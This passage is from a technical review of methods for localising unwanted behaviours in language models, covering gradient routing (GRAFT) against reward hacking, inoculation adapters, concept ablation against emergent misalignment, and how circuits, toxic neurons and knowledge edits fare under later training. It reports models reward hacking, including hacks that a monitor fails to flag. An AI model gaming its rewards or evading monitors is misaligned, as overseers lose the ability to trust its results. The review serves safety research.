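The tendency to hack extends beyond the hacks used in training, but it depends on the format of the prompts. On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly used a hack that is impossible in the puzzle, so the forget adapter had not just learned one specific hack. Its effect on LeetCode varied between the eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training format. In one, the model with both adapters hacked on 40.6% of attempts, compared with 12.3% for the starting model.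 In the other four, hacking stayed within about two points of the starting rate, and removing the forget adapter lowered task performance by three to seven points.

The forget adapter therefore also carries some useful skill, as we should expect, since unflagged attempts update both adapters. Hacking is concentrated in the forget adapter, but the adapter is not specific to hacking.

### Anchor training

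The model always uses both adapters when it attempts the target task, so training on these attempts never tests how the retain adapter works alone. Anchor training runs the model with only the retain adapter, as the developer will deploy it. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the model made 64 anchor attempts at ordinary programming problems for every 1,024 attempts at the puzzle.

Roland and colleagues had built a similar safeguard into GRAM. In their 800-million-parameter models, about four fifths of the batches of general text ran without any removable module.

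GRAFT worked about as well on the puzzle without anchors as with them. Without them, the deployed model solved 77.8% of clean puzzles and hacked on 0.4% of attempts across three runs, so the anchors cannot account for the low hack rate. Training on the anchor task alone improved puzzle-solving only slightly, so the anchors do not explain most of the gain in skill either.

Anchors mattered much more in a set of smaller experiments. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, on six simple tasks such as addition, sorting and questions about cities. When they trained without anchor updates and then removed the forget adapter, performance fell to nearly zero on two tasks and below the untrained model's level on a third. They suspect that the puzzle would also need anchors if training lasted longer than the 200 steps they used for it.

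A developer may struggle to find an anchor task that is free of hacks. In the small experiments, the researchers instead used the target task as the anchor and penalised flagged hacks only in the anchor attempts, which made up a fifth of the total. These experiments therefore tested routing combined with a reward penalty, not routing alone.

In another version, the anchors were prompts on which hacking was impossible. The deployed model then never hacked, even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt. Reward penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of the attempts were on such prompts. But the anchor prompts also taught the intended task directly, so this version is weaker evidence that GRAFT preserves what the model learns from the other attempts.

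### Smaller and larger models

On average across the six small environments, penalties and filtering left a model that hacked almost only in ways the monitor could not detect. GRAFT's deployed model hacked less than any other method's model and still improved on the intended task. The result largely held when the monitor was less reliable. Even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it could have detected, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially. GRAFT produced less hacking than a reward penalty at every level of reliability, though it often performed worse on the task.

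These runs included a KL penalty towards the frozen base model, with a weight of 0.05. The penalty was also routed, so on flagged attempts it could affect only the forget adapter. The Qwen3-8B runs had no KL penalty, which shows that GRAFT can localise a behaviour without one. The tests covered only arithmetic and programming, so they do not show that the model kept its general language ability. Freezing the base model and adding small adapters limits the possible damage, but measuring perplexity on ordinary text would have been a useful check.

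In the largest experiment, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recordings of more capable models working on multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of these and left all other recordings unlabelled, so about 44% of the unlabelled recordings contained hacks. A random 1% of the unlabelled recordings served as anchors. Hacks among the anchors matter less here than in reinforcement learning, where a hack that earns a reward becomes more frequent in later attempts.

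The evaluation used 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to look for hacks. With the instruction, the deployed GRAFT model never hacked, while the untrained model hacked on about 30% of tasks and the version without routing on about 80%. A model trained only on the honest examples also hacked on about 30%, and GRAFT solved as many tasks legitimately as that model did.

Without the instruction, the hacking rate stayed below about 5% for nearly every method, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run, so these differences are uncertain.

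The zero is surprising because the frozen model hacked on 30% of tasks, and removing the forget adapter cannot change the frozen model. The retain adapter must therefore be suppressing the hacking. Perhaps it learned to counteract the forget adapter on honest examples, and kept suppressing hacking after the forget adapter was removed. This would be a form of the co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues found when masking gradients, though here the effect is welcome. It would also mean that the deployed model differs from one that was never trained on hacks. As Ward and colleagues note, a developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction.

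### Why the unflagged hacks disappeared too

Unflagged hacks did not persist after the removable adapter was taken out, even though they earn a high reward and update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons for this.

The simplest explanation is that undetected hacks bring little extra reward once the model earns the full reward through flagged ones. This is what happened with the arithmetic puzzle, where the undetectable kinds did not become more common even with both adapters in place. In that experiment, GRAFT avoided the penalty that would have encouraged the model to learn undetected hacks, rather than removing ones it had already learned.

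This cannot explain the 32-billion-parameter result, where the training data was fixed and full of unlabelled hacks, or those small experiments in which the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training. In these cases, the forget adapter may already have made such hacks likely, which leaves less error for the retain adapter to learn from. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation.

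Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, provide some support for that explanation. They first train an adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it, train a second adapter on mixed data while the first is active, and then discard the first. This suppressed unwanted behaviours such as sycophancy and hate speech across nine experiments. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the suppression depended on what the first adapter had learned. However, GRAFT did better than this method in the experiment on Qwen3-32B, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation.

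The remaining possibility is absorption into the forget adapter, but the evidence for it is weak. Exploratory tests with GRAFT did not find the strong separation in gradient size that Shilov and colleagues reported.

Both inoculation and absorption require flagged and unflagged hacks to have enough in common. The researchers tested this by swapping which forms the monitor flags in three of the small environments. GRAFT still brought hacking close to zero in two of them, but in the third the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. The researchers attribute the two successes to the monitor still detecting a substantial share of the hacks. This fits the rates before training, when the swapped monitor would have flagged about 41% and 67% of hacks in the two successful environments but only 19% in the third.

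The 32-billion-parameter experiment did not test this kind of failure, because the researchers chose the labelled hacks at random. A toxicity classifier that misses implied hatred would resemble the swapped monitor much more closely than random labels do.

GRAFT can also fail when the model stops attempting the intended task. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the model with both adapters tried to hack on every prompt, so it had no honest attempts to learn from. A reward penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest attempts worthwhile. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. A language model acting as the monitor might make quite different mistakes.

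### Blocking a concept instead of giving it a place

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) also tries to control what a model learns without changing the training data, but it has no equivalent of the forget adapter. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They look for directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, for example by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They then fine-tune the original model again and remove those directions at every step. If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, an activation $h$ becomes

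$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_i^\top h)\,v_i.$$

This also blocks the gradient along those directions. After training, the model runs normally, with the directions available again.

The researchers tested CAFT on emergent misalignment from insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the researchers' post reports an 18-fold reduction, while the paper's abstract reports a tenfold one. For Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, the reduction was sixfold. Removing directions that a person had interpreted and chosen worked better than removing random ones.

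Why it works is less clear. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the directions from the activations but did not block the gradients. This worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model but had no benefit in the other, where blocking only the gradients recovered most of the effect. Changing the activations may sometimes push the model towards misalignment during training, which would reduce the training pressure to learn it, as in inoculation.

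The model may also represent the same concept along directions that CAFT did not remove. Drake and Eberstadt tested a similar intervention in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 4.4%. In a full fine-tune of a 32-billion-parameter model, removal cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, leaving almost half of the misalignment.

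Riché and colleagues found that CAFT was worse on average than their adapters at suppressing the unwanted behaviour while keeping the wanted one, though the margins of error were wide. CAFT also leaves no component to monitor, steer or delete, which matters more for localisation. A successful run shows that the model learned the task without relying on certain directions, but this does not establish that the concept is now in a specific component.

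### Further training

Unlike Roland and colleagues, Ward and colleagues report no training after the removal. There is little reason to assume GRAFT's removal would last if someone trained the deployed model on the same puzzle without routing. The frozen part is the same model that learned to hack the first time, and only the retain adapter could make it learn differently.

The experiments also do not show whether hacking would stay in the forget adapter if a developer kept both adapters and trained them further without routing. Routing was active throughout training, so it could keep directing flagged hacks to the forget adapter. Once routing stops, every new hack can update both adapters, as in the comparison without routing, where removing the forget adapter left a hack rate of 22%. But that comparison never used routing, and an adapter that already carries the behaviour might continue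 to absorb most of it.

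## Whether components keep their role under further training

None of the localisation experiments described so far continued training without the localising objective and then retested which components carried the concept. The nearest evidence comes from studies that followed components through ordinary training after finding them in a trained model or editing them to insert a fact. In these studies, a behaviour often survives while the attention heads that produce it change, and inserted facts often fade. Preference tuning against toxicity barely changes the neurons that promote toxic words, and changes elsewhere in the network counteract them.

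### What later training does to a component

If the model does not use a component when predicting the new text, changing the component would not lower the loss, so its own weights get almost no gradient. However, the layers that supply its input and use its output can still change, and the loss on the new text does not rise if this disrupts the component's old role.

Suppose training has concentrated toxicity in the invented head A, so that on a toxic prompt A adds $a=2$ and B adds $b=0$. Both heads then train further with the loss $\tfrac12(a+b-T)^2$, where $T$ is the total that best fits the new text. Ordinary training changes both heads equally, as in the gradient routing example.

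| Further training | A adds | B adds | Total | Total after deleting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Text as toxic as before ($T=2$) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| More toxic text ($T=4$) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Training against toxicity ($T=0$) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

As before, the continuation is toxic if the total exceeds 0.5. Further training on toxic text spreads the concept to B, so deleting A no longer removes the toxicity. Training against toxicity makes the output polite, but A still adds 1 and B subtracts 1, so deleting B would bring the toxicity back. With 100 heads instead of two, training against toxicity would change each head by only 0.02, and A would still add 1.98.

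The second row is less reliable than it looks because, as with the KL penalty, the loss does not prevent computation from shifting from A to B. Real components also differ in how strongly they affect the output, so training would not divide changes equally between them.

### Toxic neurons before and after preference tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. If $y_+$ is the polite continuation of a prompt, $y_-$ the toxic one, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

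$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the polite continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the original, so DPO has a form of KL penalty built in.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO does to the neurons that promote toxic words. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The researchers trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium and picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults. The researchers then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences,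 stopping after about 6,000 pairs.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights barely changed, and every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons could still promote the same words, but they activated less often.

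Lee and colleagues traced this to an offset, a consistent shift that moves the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons. Many neurons in earlier layers contribute to the offset, including nearly idle ones. An idle neuron in GPT-2 usually outputs a small negative number instead of exactly zero, so a slight change in its vector still has a small effect, and thousands of these effects add up. When the researchers made a few toxic neurons in the tuned model easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed these neurons without erasing them.

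Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the changes are small and widespread, but dispute how much of the improvement comes from lower activations in toxic neurons. In the original version of each of four models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in toxic neurons explained the improvement, this change alone should reproduce most of it. The table shows average toxicity as scored by Detoxify.

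| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | Half of all neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |

The last column is for a much larger set, the 52% to 58% of MLP neurons whose output moved away from the toxicity direction during DPO. Changing these neurons reproduced most of DPO's effect or exceeded it. This is partly because Yang and colleagues left out the neurons whose output had moved toward that direction. The result is still good evidence that the improvement is spread across many neurons, because changing a few hundred could not reproduce it.

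The two papers' results are compatible, because the toxic neurons can still be enough to make the tuned model toxic even if reducing their activity explains little of the drop in toxicity from tuning.

Yang and colleagues' result also raises doubt about whether toxicity was concentrated in the toxic neurons before DPO. Their method holds each of these neurons at one average value, so its activation no longer varies with the prompt. This is close to an ablation, and it lowered toxicity by less than 2% in Gemma and Llama. Most of the toxicity in those models may therefore never have depended on these neurons, unless other parts of the network compensated. In that case, DPO did not move toxicity away from these neurons, because little of it was concentrated there to begin with. A direct test would ablate the same neurons before and after DPO and compare the effects, but neither paper's main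 experiments include this test.

Lee and colleagues suggest the KL term explains why the changes are so small and widespread. They contrast their result with earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, without a KL term, mainly changed late layers. But changes can be widespread without a KL term, as in the invented example and in Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. Running DPO with different values of $\beta$ and comparing how widely the changes spread would help settle the question.

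This kind of training would be a hard test for a deliberately concentrated concept. If a developer concentrated toxicity in 18 heads and then applied DPO to the whole model, those heads could keep almost the same weights while the rest of the network learned to cancel their effect. A monitor on those heads might still detect toxicity that no longer reaches the output.

### The same function in different heads

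In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each of which has 154 saved checkpoints.

One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and others lower the probability of the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function near the end of training,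 just as a head in another layer gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

The method of solving the name task also stayed the same. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that were then performing each step and measured how much of the relevant effect ran through them. The heads that directly write the answer accounted for more than 70% throughout, and the scores for the other steps were generally above 50%. Because they chose the heads afresh each time, these figures show that the function persisted but don't show whether it stayed in the same heads. The change of heads matters more than this persistence to a developer who monitors one particular head.

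Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer, although some circuits changed substantially even late in training. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may keep performance stable, but they did not test this. The name mover kept its role for some 26 billion tokens, which is somewhat reassuring because most fine-tuning runs use far fewer. But fine-tuning usually changes the kind of text, while Pythia's pretraining continued on the same kind.

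### Circuits under fine-tuning

Some studies find that the heads involved in a task stay nearly unchanged after fine-tuning, while others find a largely different set. The most direct comparison is in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which measured the same heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after its developers' instruction tuning. The late heads, which retrieve the answer to a question, had almost identical effects in the two versions (an average of about 0.12 for the ten strongest). The early heads, which carry an opinion the user stated, had larger effects after tuning. The ten that were strongest in the tuned model averaged 0.116, up from 0.051 before tuning.

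The real strengthening is probably smaller than that doubling suggests, because heads chosen for being strong in the tuned model will tend to look weaker in any other version, partly by chance. Across all the early heads, effects in the tuned model rose by about 1.33 for every 1 in the base model. Even so, this is a good example of a location that persisted through substantial further training, and the part of the mechanism that grew was the one tuning made more useful.

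*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found a similar reuse of existing heads. Some models treat an empty reasoning block in the prompt as a signal to answer without thinking first. Only five to seven heads in each model gave this block at least 10% of their attention, and preventing the heads from attending to it moved the model towards its thinking mode. Reinforcement learning then changed the models largely through the same heads. A few heads that already have a strong effect on the output also tend to have large gradients, so later training can change the behaviour efficiently through them.

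The circuit changed much more in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The original circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the model's total. The new circuit included 68% of those heads after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning. However, circuits this large overlap a great deal by chance. A random set of heads as large as the circuit after reinforcement learning would include about 51% of the original heads, and one as large as the circuit after supervised fine-tuning would include 46%. The supervised model therefore kept hardly more of the original heads than chance would predict. Some of the apparent change may come from the circuit search, which could pick different heads even in an unchanged model.

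New heads can also join the circuit while the old ones keep working. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examined heads that infer a task from worked examples in the prompt. Post-training appeared to leave these heads unchanged and to add another way of inferring the task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared circuits before and after training for reasoning, found heads that were active only afterwards, and ablated them to check that performance depended on them. If later training adds a second mechanism for toxicity, ablating the original heads would still have some effect but would no longer remove the concept.

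The connections between heads may change even if the same heads stay in the circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematics problem that the models initially solved badly. In the three tasks for which the main text reports rates, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as fast as its components, relative to the initial number of each. A steering vector computed before fine-tuning may therefore have a different effect afterwards if later components use the head's output differently. However, the circuits studied were for the tasks being trained, so the results show how a mechanism changes as it improves, not what happens to an unrelated concept.

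*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) summarises such studies, including cases where fine-tuning strengthens a circuit, bypasses it or covers it with a thin layer of new behaviour. It also cites a finding that activity along a model's connections became less concentrated after online reinforcement learning, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the training method and on whether the new task uses the old mechanism, so a developer cannot safely assume that a map made before fine-tuning still applies. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict the new map from the original weights. In tests on Mistral-7B, its predictions matched the fine-tuned model's circuits better than maps of the original model did.

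### Facts written into chosen layers

Knowledge editing comes closer to deliberate localisation, because the experimenter chooses where to write the new information. A typical edit changes MLP weights in one or a few layers so that the model completes "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Microsoft". Researchers can then fine-tune the edited model on unrelated text and check whether it still gives the new answer.

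Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts learned in pretraining. They removed fine-tuning text that shared key words with the facts, so that the data could neither contradict nor reinforce them. In GPT-2 XL, editing lowered accuracy on the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning barely changed it after that. Edited facts usually survived fine-tuning less well.

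In the Microsoft example, the researchers wrote the new answer with ROME, a method that edits a single layer, and the edit faded quickly when they fine-tuned the model on general web text.

| Stage | Probability of "Apple" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | not in the top three | Microsoft (0.26) |
| After the edit | 0.992 | Apple |
| 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | 0.297 | Apple |
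| 0.8 epochs | 0.126 | Intel (0.18) |
| 1.2 epochs | 0.049 | Intel (0.17) |
| 2 epochs | not in the top three | Intel (0.25) |

After further training, the model gave neither the edited answer, "Apple", nor the original one, but named another technology company. The edited facts usually changed in this way. The edit was lost even though the edited model had given "Apple" a probability of 99%, much higher than it gave to most of the pretrained facts that lasted.

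Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive fine-tuning across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit, which writes new facts into directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses. The models were fine-tuned on commonsense reasoning questions.

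| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The share of edits that survive therefore ranges from nearly all to about a quarter. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits to GPT-J survive better because its MLP matrices are larger, but this does not explain why LoRA damaged them more than full fine-tuning did. LoRA freezes the edited weights and trains a correction alongside them, so edits can stop working even though the weights that store them are unchanged.

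The paper's abstract reports a smaller worst-case loss, 25% of successful edits in GPT-J after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's success rates, which fell from 89.8% to 50.0% in the same setting with LoRA. If each edit either succeeds or fails, at least 44% of the successful ones must have been lost.

AlphaEdit's edits usually survived fine-tuning less well than those of another method, MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's use of directions that have little effect on the model's other outputs, which fine-tuning can overwrite without raising its loss. They did not test this directly, but it fits the general mechanism. If changing a location doesn't affect the model's other outputs, training on ordinary text does nothing to preserve what is stored there.

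### Freezing the edited layers

Wen and Zhang found that edits survive much better when the fine-tuned layers are far from the edited layer. In one test, they edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and fine-tuned only the layers above layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived as this cutoff rose, and at 40 they survived as well as pretrained facts. All the models were trained to the same loss on the new text, so the models with more frozen layers had not simply learned less. In another test, they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned only a window of five layers. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10.

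Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They edited Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited. With 100 edits, the success rate fell to 72%, compared with 98% after fine-tuning all layers. With 1,000 edits, the rates were 60% and 91%. Freezing the edited layers appeared to make the edits less stable, which would be very surprising.

This comparison probably contains an error. The figures for all-layer fine-tuning, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to the paper's main results for a different model, GPT-2 XL, tuned with an adapter method called DoRA. The main results for Llama 2 with DoRA are 61.00% and 56.90%. If those are the right figures, freezing the edited layers raised survival from 61% to 72% with 100 edits and from 57% to 60% with 1,000.

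On that reading, the two papers agree on the direction but differ greatly on the size of the benefit. One reason may be what else they froze. A simple edit works like Beniwal and Singh's toxicity edit with the sign reversed. It adds a chosen change $\delta$ to the layer's output when the layer receives $k$, its input for the edited fact. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers so that the same prompt now produces the input $k'$, the edit adds only

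$$\delta\,\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}.$$

If $k'$ has the same length as $k$ but a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it, the edit has 70% of its intended effect, even though the edited weights have not changed. Later layers may also respond differently to what the edit adds. Cheng and colleagues left the earlier and later layers free to change. In their threshold test, Wen and Zhang froze every layer up to the threshold, so the edited layer's input stayed nearly the same. Neither of their tests froze the edited layer alone while training everything else, so their results do not show that this would be enough to preserve the edit.

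Freezing leaves the model fewer weights with which to learn the new task. With DoRA-style adapters or full fine-tuning, a developer might instead penalise changes in the edited layers' activations, as Cheng and colleagues propose. This would protect against changes in the layers' inputs as well as their weights, but they did not test it.

### Is concentration itself fragile?

Wen and Zhang suspect that edits are fragile because they are more localised than pretrained knowledge, which is probably spread over many layers. If so, concentrating a concept would make it more vulnerable to later training. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because the edited facts are also false, conflict with related facts from pretraining, and appeared in very few phrasings during training.

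The comparison between editing methods doesn't clearly support the idea either. MEMIT's edits, which are spread over six layers, survived less well than ROME's single-layer edits, perhaps because MEMIT wrote ten facts at once. MALMEN's edits to the last six layers survived about as well as pretrained knowledge in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits survived poorly after fine-tuning on web text, but better than the other methods' edits when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the editing data, short factual statements.

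The components in this section were either found in ordinary models or changed by an edit that inserted a fact. Training with an objective that concentrates a concept in a few components, such as gradient routing or the PNS objective in CausalDetox, differs from both cases. It uses thousands of varied examples, so the concept should be less brittle than a fact inserted through one sentence. But if it succeeds, it also removes the redundancy that lets an ordinary model keep performing a task when one head stops contributing.

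The effect of losing that redundancy depends on the later training data. If the data contain no toxicity, the chosen heads may slowly stop working, as many edits do, and no other weights need to replace them. If the data contain toxic text, any weakening of the heads raises the loss, and training can restore the ability through any trainable weights. Some of the ability would then end up outside the chosen heads, as in the third row of the invented example. Freezing the heads would not prevent this and could encourage it, because only the other weights could change.

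Keeping gradient routing on during later training is a more promising way to hold a concept in place, because it controls which parts of the model new toxic examples can change. However, a developer would have to label toxic text in every later round, including rounds run by customers who fine-tune the model themselves. Absorption might reduce the labelling needed, but the experiments on absorption used models that were still training with at least some routed examples.

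Testing persistence on a single kind of later text would therefore be misleading. A useful experiment would be to train separate copies of one model with a concentrated concept on harmless text, on text with the original share of toxicity, and with DPO against toxicity, then repeat the ablations on each copy. The harmless text would test whether the components lose their role when the concept goes unused, the mixed text whether the concept spreads to other components, and DPO whether the rest of the network learns to cancel it.

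## Retraining after the concept's components are removed

When researchers find a concept's components in a finished model and delete or edit them, further training can bring the concept back. The remaining parameters may still hold most of what the model needs to rebuild the concept because, unlike in SGTM, nothing has kept it out of them. How much returns also depends on which components the researchers chose.

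### Pruning the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, carried out an early test of this on small models. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, for three epochs to label the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responds to place names and to other words. If $\mu_n^{\text{place}}$ and $\mu_n^{\text{other}}$ are the average activations of neuron $n$ on the two kinds of word, its score is

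$$r_n = \big|\mu_n^{\text{place}} - \mu_n^{\text{other}}\big|.$$

The numbering in the paper suggests that these "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not the neurons inside MLP blocks. Lo and colleagues set the weights of the top-ranked half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the same task. They did the same with DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters. For comparison, they also pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons.

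The table shows the F1 score for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names that it finds, and 1 is perfect.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, top half pruned | DistilGPT2, random half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
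| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs of retraining. In a single run, its score on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning and rose to 0.941 after retraining. Pruning the neurons for people's names gave a similar result.

This shows that half of DistilBERT's neurons are enough to do the task, but it is weaker evidence that removed knowledge came back. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned to recognise them again from the labels. Retraining also took two epochs, which is not especially fast when the original fine-tuning took three. A useful control would have been a model with the same neurons removed but no earlier fine-tuning on the task. If it learned just as quickly, the original fine-tuning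 would have left nothing that helped with retraining.

### Were they the right neurons?

Pruning the top-ranked half of DistilGPT2 lowered its score by 11%, while pruning a random half lowered it by 51%. If the ranking had found the neurons that the model relies on for names, pruning the top-ranked half should have caused the larger drop. Lo and colleagues write that they would expect the larger drop from random pruning because random neurons probably don't carry coherent concepts that the task needs, but that is a reason to expect a smaller drop.

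The layers the neurons came from may explain the result. The paper lists seven layers for a model that has six, so the first is presumably the token embeddings, on which every later layer depends. Only 1% of DistilGPT2's top-ranked neurons were in that layer, compared with about 14% expected in a random selection. In DistilBERT, 12% of the top-ranked neurons were in the embedding layer, and the model collapsed. The collapse may therefore reflect general damage, especially since the score for all names fell by as much as the score for place names. Lo and colleagues did not prune random neurons in DistilBERT, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

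The comparison also weakens the paper's claim that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons. The concept-pruned DistilGPT2 had lost little performance, so there was not much to recover. Both pruned versions eventually scored higher than the original, probably because the original had not finished learning after three epochs. A fair test of recovery would compare both with an unpruned model trained for the same number of extra epochs.

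### Where the place names reappeared

Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept returned in earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. However, pruning had deleted about 77% of the last layer's neurons and only 47% of those two layers earlier, so the last layer had fewer neurons left to relearn anything. Lo and colleagues say they adjust for this, although their percentages add up to 100% across the layers, as unadjusted shares would. The surviving neurons in the last two layers were still the most responsive on average.

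The other models do not clearly support the conclusion. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. (The paper describes this model as having 1.5 billion parameters, but lists 12 layers plus the embeddings, which fits the 124-million-parameter version.) For DistilGPT2 before pruning, one table puts 26% of the most responsive neurons in the last layer and another puts 7% there. In each table, the figures before pruning resemble the other table's figures after retraining, so one table may have its columns reversed.

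Place names also tended to return in neurons that had previously responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron had responded most strongly to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was back among them. To measure this more generally, the researchers compared the meanings of each neuron's top five words before and after. They caution that the link is only a tendency. In the experiment on people's names, the two layers that responded most strongly after retraining had average similarities of only 0.11 and 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

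### Looking up a fact and stating it

Lo and colleagues ranked all neurons that respond to a concept in the same way, regardless of their role. Guo and colleagues instead chose components by their role in recalling facts. Earlier research had divided recall into two stages. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, for example, MLP blocks in early layers first add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later heads and MLP blocks then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

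Causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, pick components by their effect on the output. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues instead trained probes to read an athlete's sport after each layer. They chose the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact, a dataset of more varied facts, has too many possible answers for such probes, so they first identified the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLP blocks that influence the answer through those components.

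In the main relearning test, the researchers trained the selected components to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, while other loss terms preserved the remaining facts and general language ability. The output-based, lookup and random selections contained the same number of parameters. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. This is a better test than retraining and testing on the same athletes, because one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's. If the true answers return for the athletes left out of retraining, the edited model must still have contained them.

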